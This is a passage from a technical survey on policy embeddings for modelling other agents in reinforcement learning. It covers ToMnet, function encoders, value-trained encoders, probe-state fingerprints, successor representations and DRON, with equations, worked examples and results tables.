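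In another version, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a fifth of the agents a higher penalty for moving, 0.5, and these agents generally went for the nearest object. ToMnet learned to tell from a single trajectory which kind an agent was. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange again from anywhere on the new map. If it had instead taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would probably take a nearby one again. Classical methods reach such conclusions by searching for rewards that would explain the agent's behaviour, which is slow. ToMnet does most of its computation during training and needs only one pass through the network for a new agent.

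Agents with neural-network policies were harder to predict. Rabinowitz and colleagues used blind agents with memory, sighted agents without memory, and sighted agents with memory. They trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on another 120. The table gives the action loss on the test agents, along with its conversion to the typical (geometric mean) probability that ToMnet gave to the action taken.

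| Networks in use | Action loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| With both, but another agent's character vector | 1.69 | 0.18 |

The predictions relied heavily on the embedding. With the wrong agent's vector (last row), ToMnet did worse than random guessing among five actions. The full system's loss was almost the same on the training agents (0.72) as on the test agents. It generalised well, but this was easy because the test agents had the same designs, tasks and preferences as the training agents and differed only in the random seeds of their training.

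### Beliefs that nobody labelled

Psychologists often test for theory of mind with a story in which a character puts an object away and leaves, and someone else then moves it. Children who understand false beliefs expect the character to look in the old place. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a gridworld version. An agent saw its preferred object, then walked away to reach a subgoal. Sometimes the objects swapped places while it was there. If the agent was too far away to see the swap, it acted as though nothing had changed. ToMnet largely predicted this, even though its own input included the swap.

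ToMnet may simply have learned that agents react to nearby changes and not to distant ones. Consistent with this, the reactions it predicted weakened gradually with distance, whereas the agents' field of view had a sharp edge. But when it was trained on agents with different fields of view, it predicted different reactions for each kind, so it had at least inferred from past behaviour how far each could see. The results were much the same when training included no swaps.

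Observed behaviour was not enough to train ToMnet to state the agents' beliefs explicitly. Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train the agents to report where they thought each object was, and then train ToMnet to predict the reports. They acknowledge that such labels are much scarcer outside a simulation. They also found little structure in an eight-dimensional embedding until they added a penalty on how much information it could hold. Two of the dimensions then separated the three designs, and two others separated the preferred objects. From the embedding, the researchers also learned that some of the memoryless agents followed walls on their left and others on their right.

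### Cloning one episode from another

Grover and colleagues use a plainer encoder. It ignores order altogether and averages the vectors of all the samples in an episode $e$:

$$z(e) = \frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{(s,b)\in e}\phi(s,b)$$

For training, they take two different episodes $e_1$ and $e_2$ by the same agent. The network computes the embedding from $e_2$ and has to predict the actions in $e_1$:

$$L_{\text{im}} = -\sum_{(s,b)\in e_1}\log\hat\mu\big(b \mid s,\, z(e_2)\big)$$

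This is behavioural cloning with an extra input. If both halves of the task used the same episode, the encoder could succeed by storing details of that episode. With two episodes, it benefits only from storing what carries over between them, such as the agent's habits.

A second loss asks that the embeddings of one agent lie close together and away from those of other agents. Let $d_+$ be the distance between the embeddings of two episodes by the same agent, and $d_-$ the distance from one of them to an episode by a different agent. The triplet loss is

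$$L_{\text{id}} = \left(1 + e^{\,d_- - d_+}\right)^{-2}$$

It equals 0.25 when the two distances are the same, falls to about 0.01 when the other agent is two units further away, and rises to 0.78 when the other agent is two units closer. The hybrid version of the method minimises $L_{\text{im}} + \lambda L_{\text{id}}$, with $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.5.

Neither loss requires rewards, but both require knowing which episodes belong to the same agent. This is easy in a tournament and harder with data such as anonymous traffic recordings. The identification loss also carries a greater risk than imitation that the encoder will store information unrelated to how agents act, such as where they started, because anything that differs between agents can lower $L_{\text{id}}$.

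### Wrestling robots and coded messages

Grover and colleagues tested the embeddings in RoboSumo, a wrestling game for simulated four-legged robots. They trained 25 agents and recorded ten matches between each pair. A classifier then predicted a win, a loss or a draw from the embeddings of both wrestlers. The test with known agents used pairings absent from training. For the test with unseen agents, they trained the encoder on 15 agents and tested it on five others. The table also gives the ratio of the average distance between embeddings of the same agent to the average distance between embeddings of different agents. A lower ratio means a clearer separation.

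| Training loss | Accuracy, known agents | Accuracy, unseen agents | Distance ratio, known | Distance ratio, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Identification | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Hybrid | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The imitation loss separated the agents slightly better than the loss designed for that purpose. It also predicted match results, which were not used to train the encoder. Both findings suggest that a model of the policy is useful for other tasks. But accuracy fell considerably with unseen agents, and the differences between the losses there may be due to chance. Five agents form only ten pairs, or 100 matches, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.56 is about four matches.

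Embeddings also helped a new wrestler choose its own actions. Grover and colleagues trained new agents against five opponents, with or without the opponent's embedding as an extra input. All of them learned to win almost every match against these opponents. Against five others, the agents with embeddings won more often than those without, and the agents with hybrid embeddings did best. Replacing the embedding with zeros or with a different opponent's vector lowered the win rate, so the agents were using its content. When the new agents fought each other, the one with hybrid embeddings won 67% of its matches against the one without any, even though the encoder had been trained before these wrestlers existed.

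Grover and colleagues found that embeddings computed offline, from earlier matches among the opponents, worked better than embeddings computed online, from the opponent's previous match against the new agent. They suggest that the opponents' matches with the new agent differed from their matches with one another in ways that the embedding network did not fully capture. This fits the problem described in the previous section, since a new partner leads an agent into different states. It also makes such an encoder harder to use during play, because an observer facing an unfamiliar agent will often have only records of its own encounters with that agent.

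The other environment, ParticleWorld, is cooperative. A speaker learns the colour of a target landmark and sends a message to a listener, which has to move there. Both receive less reward the farther the listener ends up from the target. The researchers had hidden one or two of the seven message bits from each speaker in the training population, so the listeners learned different codes. A new speaker trained with six listeners and was then paired with four unfamiliar ones.

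Without embeddings, the speaker's average reward was −11.66 with the training listeners and −18.99 with new ones. Giving it the listeners' embeddings raised its reward with new listeners to −17.75 with the imitation loss, −17.68 with the identification loss and −17.20 with the hybrid. The best version recovered about a quarter of the drop in reward between training and new listeners. In this environment the identification loss separated agents best, the reverse of the result in RoboSumo. The task was also near the limit of what the learning methods could handle, because no speaker learned anything useful when trained with all 28 original listeners at once.

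Grover and colleagues ran these experiments in 2018 and left agents with memory to future work. Wang, Yang and colleagues retested the encoder in two small poker games in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). It predicted payoffs better than a transformer trained to tell agents apart, but was worse at identifying agents.

### Policies as sums of learned functions

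In the encoders described so far, one network learns to produce the embedding and another learns to use it. Ingebrand and colleagues instead treat a policy as a function and express it as a weighted sum of simpler functions, much as a Fourier series expresses a curve as a sum of waves. Their function encoder learns the simpler functions from data, and the weights serve as the embedding, so they don't need a separate encoder.

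Take a single action, "left", and let $f(s)$ be the probability that a runner goes left in state $s$. Suppose that all the runners in a population can share the basis functions $g_1, \dots, g_k$, so that only the coefficients differ from one runner to another:

$$f(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, g_i(s)$$

Write $\langle f, g\rangle$ for the average of $f(s)g(s)$ over all states, with every state counting equally. The basis is orthonormal if $\langle g_i, g_i\rangle = 1$ for every $i$ and $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle = 0$ whenever $i$ and $j$ differ. Multiplying the sum by $g_i$ and averaging then removes every term except one:

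$$\langle f, g_i\rangle = c_1\langle g_1, g_i\rangle + \dots + c_k\langle g_k, g_i\rangle = c_i$$

The observer doesn't know $f$, but it has samples. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the runner went left in sample $j$ and 0 otherwise. On average, $y_j$ equals $f(s_j)$. If the states in the samples are spread evenly over the state space, then

$$c_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j\, g_i(s_j)$$

So the embedding is a sample mean, and a function encoder is a set encoder with mean pooling in which $\phi(s,b)$ is the observed action multiplied by the basis functions. During training, the network computes the coefficients from an agent's samples, uses them to reconstruct the actions, and adjusts the basis functions to reduce the squared error. Ingebrand and colleagues do not force the basis to be orthonormal, but it tends towards orthonormality because otherwise the coefficients, and hence the reconstructions,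 are wrong.

Unlike an ordinary encoder, this construction guarantees that if a new policy is a weighted sum of policies the basis can represent, its embedding is the same weighted sum of their embeddings. For example, a runner that flips a coin at every step to decide whether to act like runner A or runner B gets a vector exactly halfway between theirs. The guarantee does not cover a runner that behaves in a way the basis cannot represent.

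But sample means are noisy. With $n$ independent, evenly spread samples and an orthonormal basis of $k$ functions, each coefficient has a variance of at most $1/n$, so the sampling error in the reconstruction is at most $k/n$. Ingebrand and colleagues use 100 basis functions, so the bound is 0.02 for 5,000 samples but 2 for 50, which is too large to guarantee anything about a probability. On a different task, predicting the movements of a simulated robot, their function encoder needed more than about 600 samples to outperform a transformer that used 200. A variant that first learns the average of all the functions, and then encodes only how each one differs from it, did well with as few as 50 samples.

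### Ten opponents in a game of tag

In the tag experiment, the opponent came from a fixed group of ten. The function encoder turned 5,000 data points on each opponent into a vector, which served as an extra input to an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Ingebrand and colleagues compared this agent with one that received no information about its opponent, and with one that received a one-hot label, a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the current opponent's place and 0 elsewhere. The agent with the function encoder did about as well as the one with the one-hot label, and both clearly outperformed the agent that received no information.

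The vector did as well as a perfect label, but with ten opponents the learning agent only needs to tell them apart. Ten arbitrary vectors would be enough if each opponent always had the same one, because the agent could learn separately how to play against each. So the experiment doesn't show that the vector's description of the policy mattered. An unfamiliar opponent would be a better test, because a one-hot label can't represent one. Ingebrand and colleagues point out that their encoder can produce a vector for a new opponent and could generalise with enough training, but they did not test this.

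A transformer that took the opponent's samples as direct input learned much more slowly than the function encoder. Neither model could use the order of the samples, since the transformer had no positional embeddings, so the comparison doesn't test whether order matters. Memory limits also restricted the transformer to between 200 and 400 examples, at most 8% of what the function encoder received. And the transformer had to use the game's rewards to learn how to interpret the samples, while the function encoder learned this from the actions in them. Training on actions may explain some of the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

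### When the record is uneven

The formula for the coefficients requires samples that cover the state space evenly, which observed behaviour almost never provides. The runner from the earlier example, which always turns left at fork A and right at fork B, can be modelled with two basis functions, $g_1$, which is 1 at both forks, and $g_2$, which is 1 at A and −1 at B. With equally many samples from each fork, both coefficients are 0.5, and the reconstructed probability of turning left is correctly $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ at A and $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ at B. With nine samples from A and one from B, both coefficients are 0.9, and the reconstructed probability of turning left at A is 1.8, which is not a valid probability.

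The textbook remedy is importance sampling, which divides each term by the probability of sampling its state. The follow-up by Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2025), in *Function Encoders*, explains why this is often impossible: in reinforcement learning, the distribution of states is very hard to estimate and depends on the policy. The paper instead computes the coefficients by least squares, choosing those that best fit the samples:

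$$c = G^{-1} m, \qquad G_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} g_i(s_l)\,g_j(s_l), \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} y_l\, g_i(s_l)$$

The vector $m$ contains the old sample means, and the matrix $G$ corrects for the overlap between basis functions in the states that occurred. In the uneven record, $m = (0.9, 0.9)$ and the two basis functions overlap by 0.8. Solving the equations gives $c = (0.5, 0.5)$, the same as for the even record. The basis functions now need only be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, rather than orthonormal.

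Least squares fully solves the problem only if the basis can represent the policy exactly and the samples cover enough states. If the basis were $g_1$ alone, the best fit would be 0.9 for the uneven record and 0.5 for the even one. More generally, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) explain that sample averages measure error mainly in the states an agent visits often, so each agent in effect gets its own measure of error. A basis that can represent all the training functions is still optimal, but they leave the consequences of having no such basis to future research.

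Later papers have mostly adopted this approach. *Function Spaces Without Kernels* (2025) uses regularised least squares and updates the coefficients from small amounts of new data. *MoS-VLA* (2025), which applies function encoders to robot control, minimises absolute instead of squared errors. *A Flow Matching Algorithm for Many-Shot Adaptation to Unseen Distributions* (2026) defines the inner product under the distribution of the inputs from the start. This definition is mathematically tidy, but it no longer aims to describe the agent equally well everywhere, and two records of the same policy can still produce different vectors.

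Unlike the values of a curve, a policy's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one, so the 2025 paper works with their logarithms. Since the observer sees an action and not its probability, the method assigns the observed action a high probability, such as 99.9%. Ingebrand and colleagues warn that this number affects how confident the model is. For agents that act at random, the effect can be large. If a runner goes left 70% of the time at a fork with two exits, averaging the logarithms yields a prediction of 94% when the assumed probability is 99.9%, and 64% when it is 80%. Averaging the actions themselves would give the correct 70%. The paper's benchmarks (polynomials, image classification, camera positions and robot dynamics) do not include a policy that chooses actions at random.

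### Good predictions from a poor embedding

Function encoders compute the vector by solving an equation. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, apply the same idea to a network in which the vector can affect the predictions in more complicated ways. For a new episode, they keep the network's weights fixed and adjust only the vector, using 40 steps of gradient descent, to fit the observed actions as closely as possible. They also train without labels showing which episodes came from the same agent, which Grover and colleagues need.

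Their results suggest that an embedding can predict actions well without capturing the policy. The experiments used simulated one-legged robots called Hoppers, with samples distributed differently in training and testing. On the largest dataset, a conventional set encoder had a median squared error of 0.313 in predicting actions, but a simple classifier could identify the policy from its embedding only 76% of the time. The fitted vectors had a higher error of 0.398, but the classifier identified the policy from them every time. Each method had only two training runs, so the exact numbers are uncertain. On the smaller original dataset, the classifier identified the policies perfectly with every method.

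Kang and Narasimhan attribute the difference to shortcuts. A network can often guess an action from the current state or from patterns in recent actions, without an embedding that separates one policy from another. An embedding can also identify an agent from the states it visits or how often it uses each action, but this may fail when the circumstances change. Fitted vectors identified Formula 1 drivers from racing data more often than the best alternative did (19% against 15%), but identified chess players less often (50% against 70%). Kang and Narasimhan have not yet tested whether fitted vectors help an agent play against an opponent.

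Predicting every action perfectly would still require the right policy, so the general argument for this kind of training holds. But an imperfect network can come very close to the minimum loss without learning the part of the policy that matters. In the earlier example, a runner takes 50 forced steps along a corridor and makes one real choice, here between two exits. A network that ignores the embedding can predict all the forced steps and guess 50-50 at the end. Its average loss is $\log 2 / 51 \approx 0.014$ per step, equivalent to giving the correct action a typical probability of 98.6%. Learning the runner's favourite exit could raise that probability by at most 1.4 percentage points, although it is the only thing the tagger needs to know.

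## The case for training on values

An observer usually models another agent because that agent's behaviour will affect the observer's reward. One can therefore train the policy embedding to predict that reward instead of the agent's actions. In the previous section's example, the runner's choice of exit barely affected the action loss, but a network must learn that choice to predict the tagger's reward well. Such a network can also use more of the embedding for habits that affect the reward.

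### Right in eight states out of nine

Suppose a teammate carries a parcel along a corridor of ten states, starting in state 1. The observer earns a reward of 1 when the teammate enters state 10, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the teammate always steps right, it arrives on its ninth step, so the observer's value at the start is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. A second teammate acts the same way in eight of the nine non-terminal states but turns back in state 5. It moves back and forth between states 4 and 5 forever, so the observer's value at the start is 0.

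If the two teammates are equally common and the observer can't tell them apart, its best prediction is "right" in eight states and 50-50 in state 5. With every state counting equally, the average action loss is $(\log 2)/9 \approx 0.077$, the same as if the observer gave the correct action a probability of 93% in every state. Despite this low loss, the observer's values are wrong. A teammate that really tossed a coin each time it was in state 5 would soon get through, so the observer would use a value of 0.36 for both teammates, when the correct values are 0.43 and 0. A network trained on values would have a large loss until it learned to tell the teammates apart.

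One can calculate how large such errors may get. Let $\mu$ be the true policy and $\hat\mu$ the predicted one, and keep the observer's own policy fixed. The rewards at each step lie between 0 and $R$. In every state, the total-variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities, is at most $\varepsilon$. Write $V$ and $\hat V$ for the observer's values under $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$, and $\hat Q(s,b)$ for its return if the modelled agent does $b$ and follows $\hat\mu$ afterwards. Then

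$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \sum_b\big[\mu(b \mid s)-\hat\mu(b \mid s)\big]\hat Q(s,b) + \gamma\sum_b\mu(b \mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,b)\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]$$

where $P$ gives the transition probabilities averaged over the observer's actions. No return can exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the first term is at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state, the second term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Hence

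$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon R}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how much a single mistake can reduce the return, and the other reflects the number of steps on which a mistake can occur.

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 500, which is uninformative because values can't exceed 100. The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$, which here means an error below 1%. An observer that plays the best response to $\hat\mu$ instead of $\mu$ can lose up to twice the bound, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate a better one.

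Bounds of this kind are often pessimistic, but errors of 5% can change the value this much. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays on a path, and it never leaves. Its value is 100. Under a model with a 5% chance at each step that the agent leaves the path for good, its value is only 16.

Supporters of action prediction can partly answer this by expanding the recursion, which shows that the error only needs to be small on average over the states the modelled agent visits, with later visits counting for less. An action-trained network learns from roughly those states, as long as the observer's own behaviour doesn't lead the agent to new ones. But with a long horizon, even the average error has to be very small.

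### A value network that takes a policy as input

Tang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function*, trained a set encoder on values. An ordinary value network estimates $V(s)$ for one policy, usually that of an agent that is still learning. Whenever the policy changes, further training gradually overwrites what the network had learned about the old one. Tang and colleagues give the network a policy embedding as a second input, so that it estimates

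$$V(s,z) \approx V^{\mu}(s)$$

With a policy-extended value function, a single network can store the values of many policies and estimate the value of a new policy from the vector that represents it.

The encoder uses mean pooling, and the embedding has 64 entries. Tang and colleagues also tried an encoder that reads the policy network's weights, which an observer in a game can't normally see.

They train the encoder with three losses. The basic one is the squared error in the predicted value, where $G$ is the return that the policy obtained from state $s$:

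$$L_{\text{val}} = \big(V(s,z)-G\big)^2$$

The gradient of this loss passes through the value network into the encoder, which therefore learns to keep whatever helps to predict returns. The second loss is behavioural cloning, as in Grover and colleagues' method: another network has to recover the policy's actions from $z$. The third is a contrastive loss. The encoder computes $z$ and $z^+$ from two random batches of samples of the same policy, and vectors $z^-_j$ from other policies. With a learned matrix $W$, the loss is

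$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log\frac{e^{z^\top W z^+}}{e^{z^\top W z^+}+\sum_j e^{z^\top W z^-_j}}$$

This is the loss of a classifier that must identify the matching vector. With four other policies and equal scores for all five candidates, the loss is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. It falls to 0.43 if the matching vector scores 2 and the others score 0.

### When values carry over to a new policy

Storing many values is useful to an observer only if the network also gives good estimates for unfamiliar policies. Tang and colleagues analyse what happens to the estimate for a policy $\mu_2$ when the network trains only on $\mu_1$. Let $f(\mu)$ be the distance between the estimated and true values of $\mu$. They assume that training multiplies $f(\mu_1)$ by at most $\kappa < 1$, and that afterwards the errors for the two policies differ by at most $L$ times the distance $d$ between the policies. If the error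 for $\mu_2$ was at least as large as the error for $\mu_1$ to begin with, then

$$f_{\text{new}}(\mu_2) \le f_{\text{new}}(\mu_1) + L\,d \le \kappa f_{\text{old}}(\mu_1) + L\,d \le \kappa f_{\text{old}}(\mu_2) + L\,d$$

Training on $\mu_1$ therefore always improves the estimate for $\mu_2$ if $f_{\text{old}}(\mu_2)$ exceeds $L\,d/(1-\kappa)$. For example, with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $L\,d = 0.2$, an error of 1 falls to 0.7 or less, but an error of 0.4 or below may not fall.

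Their main theorem compares the estimate for the new policy with the obvious alternative, which is to reuse the estimate for the old one. The new estimate is at least as good if

$$f(\mu_1)+f(\mu_2) \le \lVert V^{\mu_1}-V^{\mu_2}\rVert$$

The two teammates in the corridor have values of 0.43 and 0 at the start. If the network's errors for them are 0.1 and 0.2, the errors add up to less than 0.43, so the condition holds. The estimate for the first teammate is then at least 0.33. Using it for the second would give an error of at least 0.33, which is more than the 0.2 from the second teammate's own vector.

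Generalising beats reusing an old value if the errors are small compared with the difference between the policies. This condition is less informative than it may look, because it doesn't specify when the error for a new policy will be small. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may not hold in practice, and they conjecture that looser conditions would also be enough.

The first inequality suggests that errors will be small when the new policy is close to a familiar one and the network is smooth. But this depends on how closeness is measured. If $d$ is the share of states in which two policies act differently, the two teammates are close together, although one is worth 0.43 to the observer and the other nothing. It would be hard to separate them with a smooth function of the action probabilities. An encoder trained on values can learn to put them far apart, which is a good reason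 to train both the encoder and the network that uses its output on values.

Tang and colleagues first tested generalisation with 20,000 small random policies that moved a point around a plane. The average loss was 1.78 on the policies in the training set and 2.07 on the others. The gap is small, but both groups came from the same random generator, and the value network received each policy's 26 weights and biases instead of samples of its behaviour.

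### What the embeddings did for a learning agent

In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues modified PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and improving it. They replaced its value network with $V(s,z)$, which they trained on the agent's earlier policies as well as the current one. For each of four simulated robots, the table gives the best return reached during a run, averaged over ten runs. The embeddings in the last three columns all come from state-action pairs.

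| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Random vector as $z$ | Value loss only | With contrastive loss | With action recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 2,470 | 2,774 | 3,349 | 3,216 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 1,226 | 2,227 | 2,392 | 2,577 |
| Walker2d | 1,505 | 1,269 | 1,931 | 2,203 | 1,980 |
| Ant | 2,835 | 2,742 | 3,173 | 3,632 | 3,397 |

In the control with random vectors, the agent trained on the same old data and had a value network of the same design, but it did worse than ordinary PPO on all four robots. So the gains came from the content of the embeddings.

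The value loss alone raised returns by about 20% on average. Adding the contrastive loss brought the gain to about 37%, and adding action recovery brought it to about 33%, but runs varied too much to tell which addition is better. Learning to recover actions made the embedding better even for predicting values, so the results don't favour training on values alone. Tang and colleagues suggest a compromise between a representation with good general properties and one that keeps only what a particular problem needs.

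This is single-agent work, and its relevance to modelling others is indirect. The policies are successive versions of the agent's own, so each new one closely resembles one the network has already been trained on. The agent also receives the rewards it has to predict, whereas an observer would have to infer another agent's rewards from its actions. The returns in the table measure how well the agent learned to run or hop, not how accurately the network estimated the value of an unfamiliar policy.

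### Asking a policy what it would do

A set encoder has to make do with whatever states occur in the samples. Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, choose the states instead. They feed a policy network a fixed list of artificial "probe" states $\tilde s_1,\dots,\tilde s_k$ and join its outputs into a vector, which they call a fingerprint:

$$z = \big(\mu(\cdot \mid \tilde s_1),\dots,\mu(\cdot \mid \tilde s_k)\big)$$

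A second network predicts the policy's expected return for a whole episode from this vector. The probe states start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights, so they move towards states where the policy's choice is most informative about its return. In the corridor, a single probe at state 5 would distinguish the two teammates, which no number of samples from other states could do.

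A policy's return is a fixed function of its action probabilities, which is why a network can hope to learn it. With finitely many states, Harb and colleagues write it as

$$J(\mu) = d_0^\top(I-\gamma P_\mu)^{-1}r_\mu$$

Here $d_0$ holds the probabilities of the starting states, $P_\mu$ the transition probabilities under the policy, and $r_\mu$ the expected reward in each state. The inverse matrix equals $I+\gamma P_\mu+\gamma^2P_\mu^2+\dots$, which adds up the effects of the policy over all future steps. The network learns to approximate $J$ from examples, without access to $P_\mu$ or $r_\mu$.

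On CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, Harb and colleagues started with 1,000 random policies and discarded those with an average return above 30 out of a possible 100. They trained the network on the rest, then adjusted new policies to increase the return it predicted. With 20 probe states, these policies reached nearly the maximum return, although the network was trained only on poor ones. When the network instead received the policy's weights as one long list, the method worked only for policies with a single layer. On Swimmer, a simulated worm, all five policies improved by the method outperformed three leading algorithms of the time. Those algorithms do unusually badly on Swimmer because they discount later rewards, whereas Harb and colleagues' method does not.

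Very few probe states may be enough. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (2022), a follow-up that learns its probe states in the same way, reports that a random policy could learn optimal behaviour from knowing how to act in three states in Swimmer and five in Hopper. This supports the idea that most of a policy's behaviour has little effect on its value. The follow-up also notes that different policies may need different probe states, though it uses the same ones for all policies.

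An observer can't usually put questions to its opponent, so fingerprints are mainly useful to someone who has a copy of the policy.

### From predicted visits to values

A value prediction is tied to one set of rewards. If the rewards change, the network has to learn new values, even though the other agent behaves as before. One way round this is to predict which states the agent will visit and add the rewards later. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, gives the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted. In the convention of *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025), it is

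$$M^\mu(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_{t+1}=s') \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the agent enters $s'$ at that step and 0 otherwise. If $w(s')$ is the reward for entering $s'$, the value is

$$V^\mu(s) = \sum_{s'}M^\mu(s,s')\,w(s')$$

For the teammate that always steps right, $M(1,10) = 0.43$ and $M(1,5) = 0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The teammate that turns back never enters state 10 but enters state 5 repeatedly, so $M(1,10) = 0$ and $M(1,5) \approx 3.84$. With a reward of 1 for state 10, the formula gives values of 0.43 and 0, as before. If the observer instead earns 1 whenever the teammate enters state 5, the values are 0.73 and 3.84, and the teammate that turns back is preferable. The observer can work this out without seeing more behaviour. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) uses the same property to find new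 values and policies quickly when an agent's goals change.

ToMnet already makes predictions of this kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it to predict an agent's next action and also where the agent would go, using discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 for the second prediction. The target for that prediction was the agent's later path, so training required no information about rewards. For neural-network agents not seen in training, the loss on predicting where they would go was 2.53 without information about the agent's past and 2.04 with the full system. It rose to 3.19 when the researchers supplied another agent's character vector. The predicted maps also differed sensibly between agent designs. For example, ToMnet predicted that blind agents would go straight to the nearest wall and then turn.

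ToMnet's predicted visits always add up to one, so an observer must rescale them to calculate a value. In an episode without an end, the unscaled visits add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing the output by $1-\gamma$ recovers them. Most episodes end, though, and their totals depend on how long they last. For the teammate that always steps right, the visits add up to 6.13. Scaling them to add up to one gives state 10 a share of 0.07, and dividing that by $1-\gamma = 0.1$ would give a value of 0.70 instead of 0.43. The observer would also have to predict the length of the episode, or treat the agent as staying in the last state forever with no further reward.

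A table of visits is also impractical when there are many states. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replaces it with expected totals of a few features, such as the distance covered or the number of objects collected. The value is again a weighted sum, with one weight per feature. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) points out that this works only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

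In a game, predicted visits also assume that everyone other than the modelled agent keeps behaving as before. A runner's path depends on where the tagger goes, so a tagger that changes its policy needs new predictions even if the runner's policy stays the same. Predicted actions are more robust here because $\mu(b \mid s)$ doesn't change with the tagger's behaviour.

### Training on the observer's own rewards

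What an observer in a game mostly needs is its own value, whether this comes from the payoff in a poker hand or the time it takes to catch a runner. It knows its own rewards, so it has no need to infer anyone else's. He and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2016 with their deep reinforcement opponent network, or DRON. One network processes the state and another turns information about the opponent into a vector $z$. Together they predict $Q_1(s,a,z)$, the return that the observer can expect from action $a$ against this opponent. After each step, Q-learning compares this prediction with the reward $r$ and the best predicted value in the next state:

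$$L = \Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a',z')-Q_1(s,a,z)\Big)^2$$

This loss trains both networks, so $z$ learns to represent the opponent only through its effect on the observer's returns.

In soccer, DRON learned from features that He and colleagues had designed by hand, not from raw samples. These features included how often the opponent had approached the observer or retreated, how often it had lost the ball, and its latest move. The frequencies are averages over past moves, so they amount to mean pooling with a fixed $\phi$.

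He and colleagues compared two ways of using $z$. The simpler version joins it to the representation of the state and lets later layers work out how the two interact. The other is a mixture of experts, in which several networks each predict the action values and the opponent's vector determines the weights:

$$Q_1(s,a,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i(z)\,Q^{(i)}(s,a)$$

This copies the structure of the observer's value, which averages over what the opponent might do. Each expert can specialise in one type of opponent.

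The second test was quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players hear a question word by word and may buzz in at any time. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. Waiting reveals more clues but risks losing the question to the opponent. The opponents were records of 3,610 human players, and the opponent features were each player's number of questions answered, average buzzing point, and error rate. A network without opponent features lost an average of 1.01 points per question to the most cautious players, who buzzed in the last quarter of the question. The mixture of experts gained 0.56 against them, and the simpler version gained 0.81. In one example question, the mixture of experts almost always buzzed just before its opponent.

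Both versions of DRON can also learn to predict the opponent's actions from the same vector. He et al. tested whether this extra task helped. For the quiz, the task was to predict when the opponent would buzz. The table gives average rewards.

| Network | Soccer, values only | Soccer, with actions | Quiz bowl, values only | Quiz bowl, with actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent features | 0.616 | – | 0.95 | – |
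| Simple version | 0.660 | 0.672 | 1.04 | 1.34 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.675 | 0.664 | 1.29 | 1.00 |

Predicting actions helped the simple version and hurt the mixture of experts in both games. He et al. suggest that the mixture learns its own classification of opponents from the action values, and that the extra task may not match this classification. The simple version has no such classification, so it benefits from any signal that makes opponents easier to distinguish. A later system, DPIQN, still predicted actions. According to *BRExIt* (2022), DPIQN merged DRON's two parts into a single network and reused the features for predicting the opponent's policy when estimating action values.

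Unlike action prediction, training on the observer's rewards may produce a poor embedding if the observer's policy is poor, because the rewards depend on what the observer does. Suppose a tagger always waits in the middle of the field and catches nobody. It gets the same reward from a runner that hides in the north as from one that hides in the south, so a network trained only to predict the value of waiting need not learn to distinguish them, even though the tagger needs this distinction to improve.

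DRON largely avoids the problem because it predicts a value for each action and explores. During training, its agents chose a random action 30% of the time at first and 10% later. In the tag example from the first section, trying the north corner first earns more against a northern runner than against a southern one. Once the tagger has tried this often enough, the difference affects the loss.

### Rewards compared with actions and states

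Ten years after DRON, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared the observer's future rewards with other training targets. Their architecture, MIX, has four recurrent encoders. Each receives only the observer's own observations and previous actions, and learns to predict a different target: the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, a future state of the game, or the observer's rewards over the next few steps. The first three targets require information about the opponents, but only during training.

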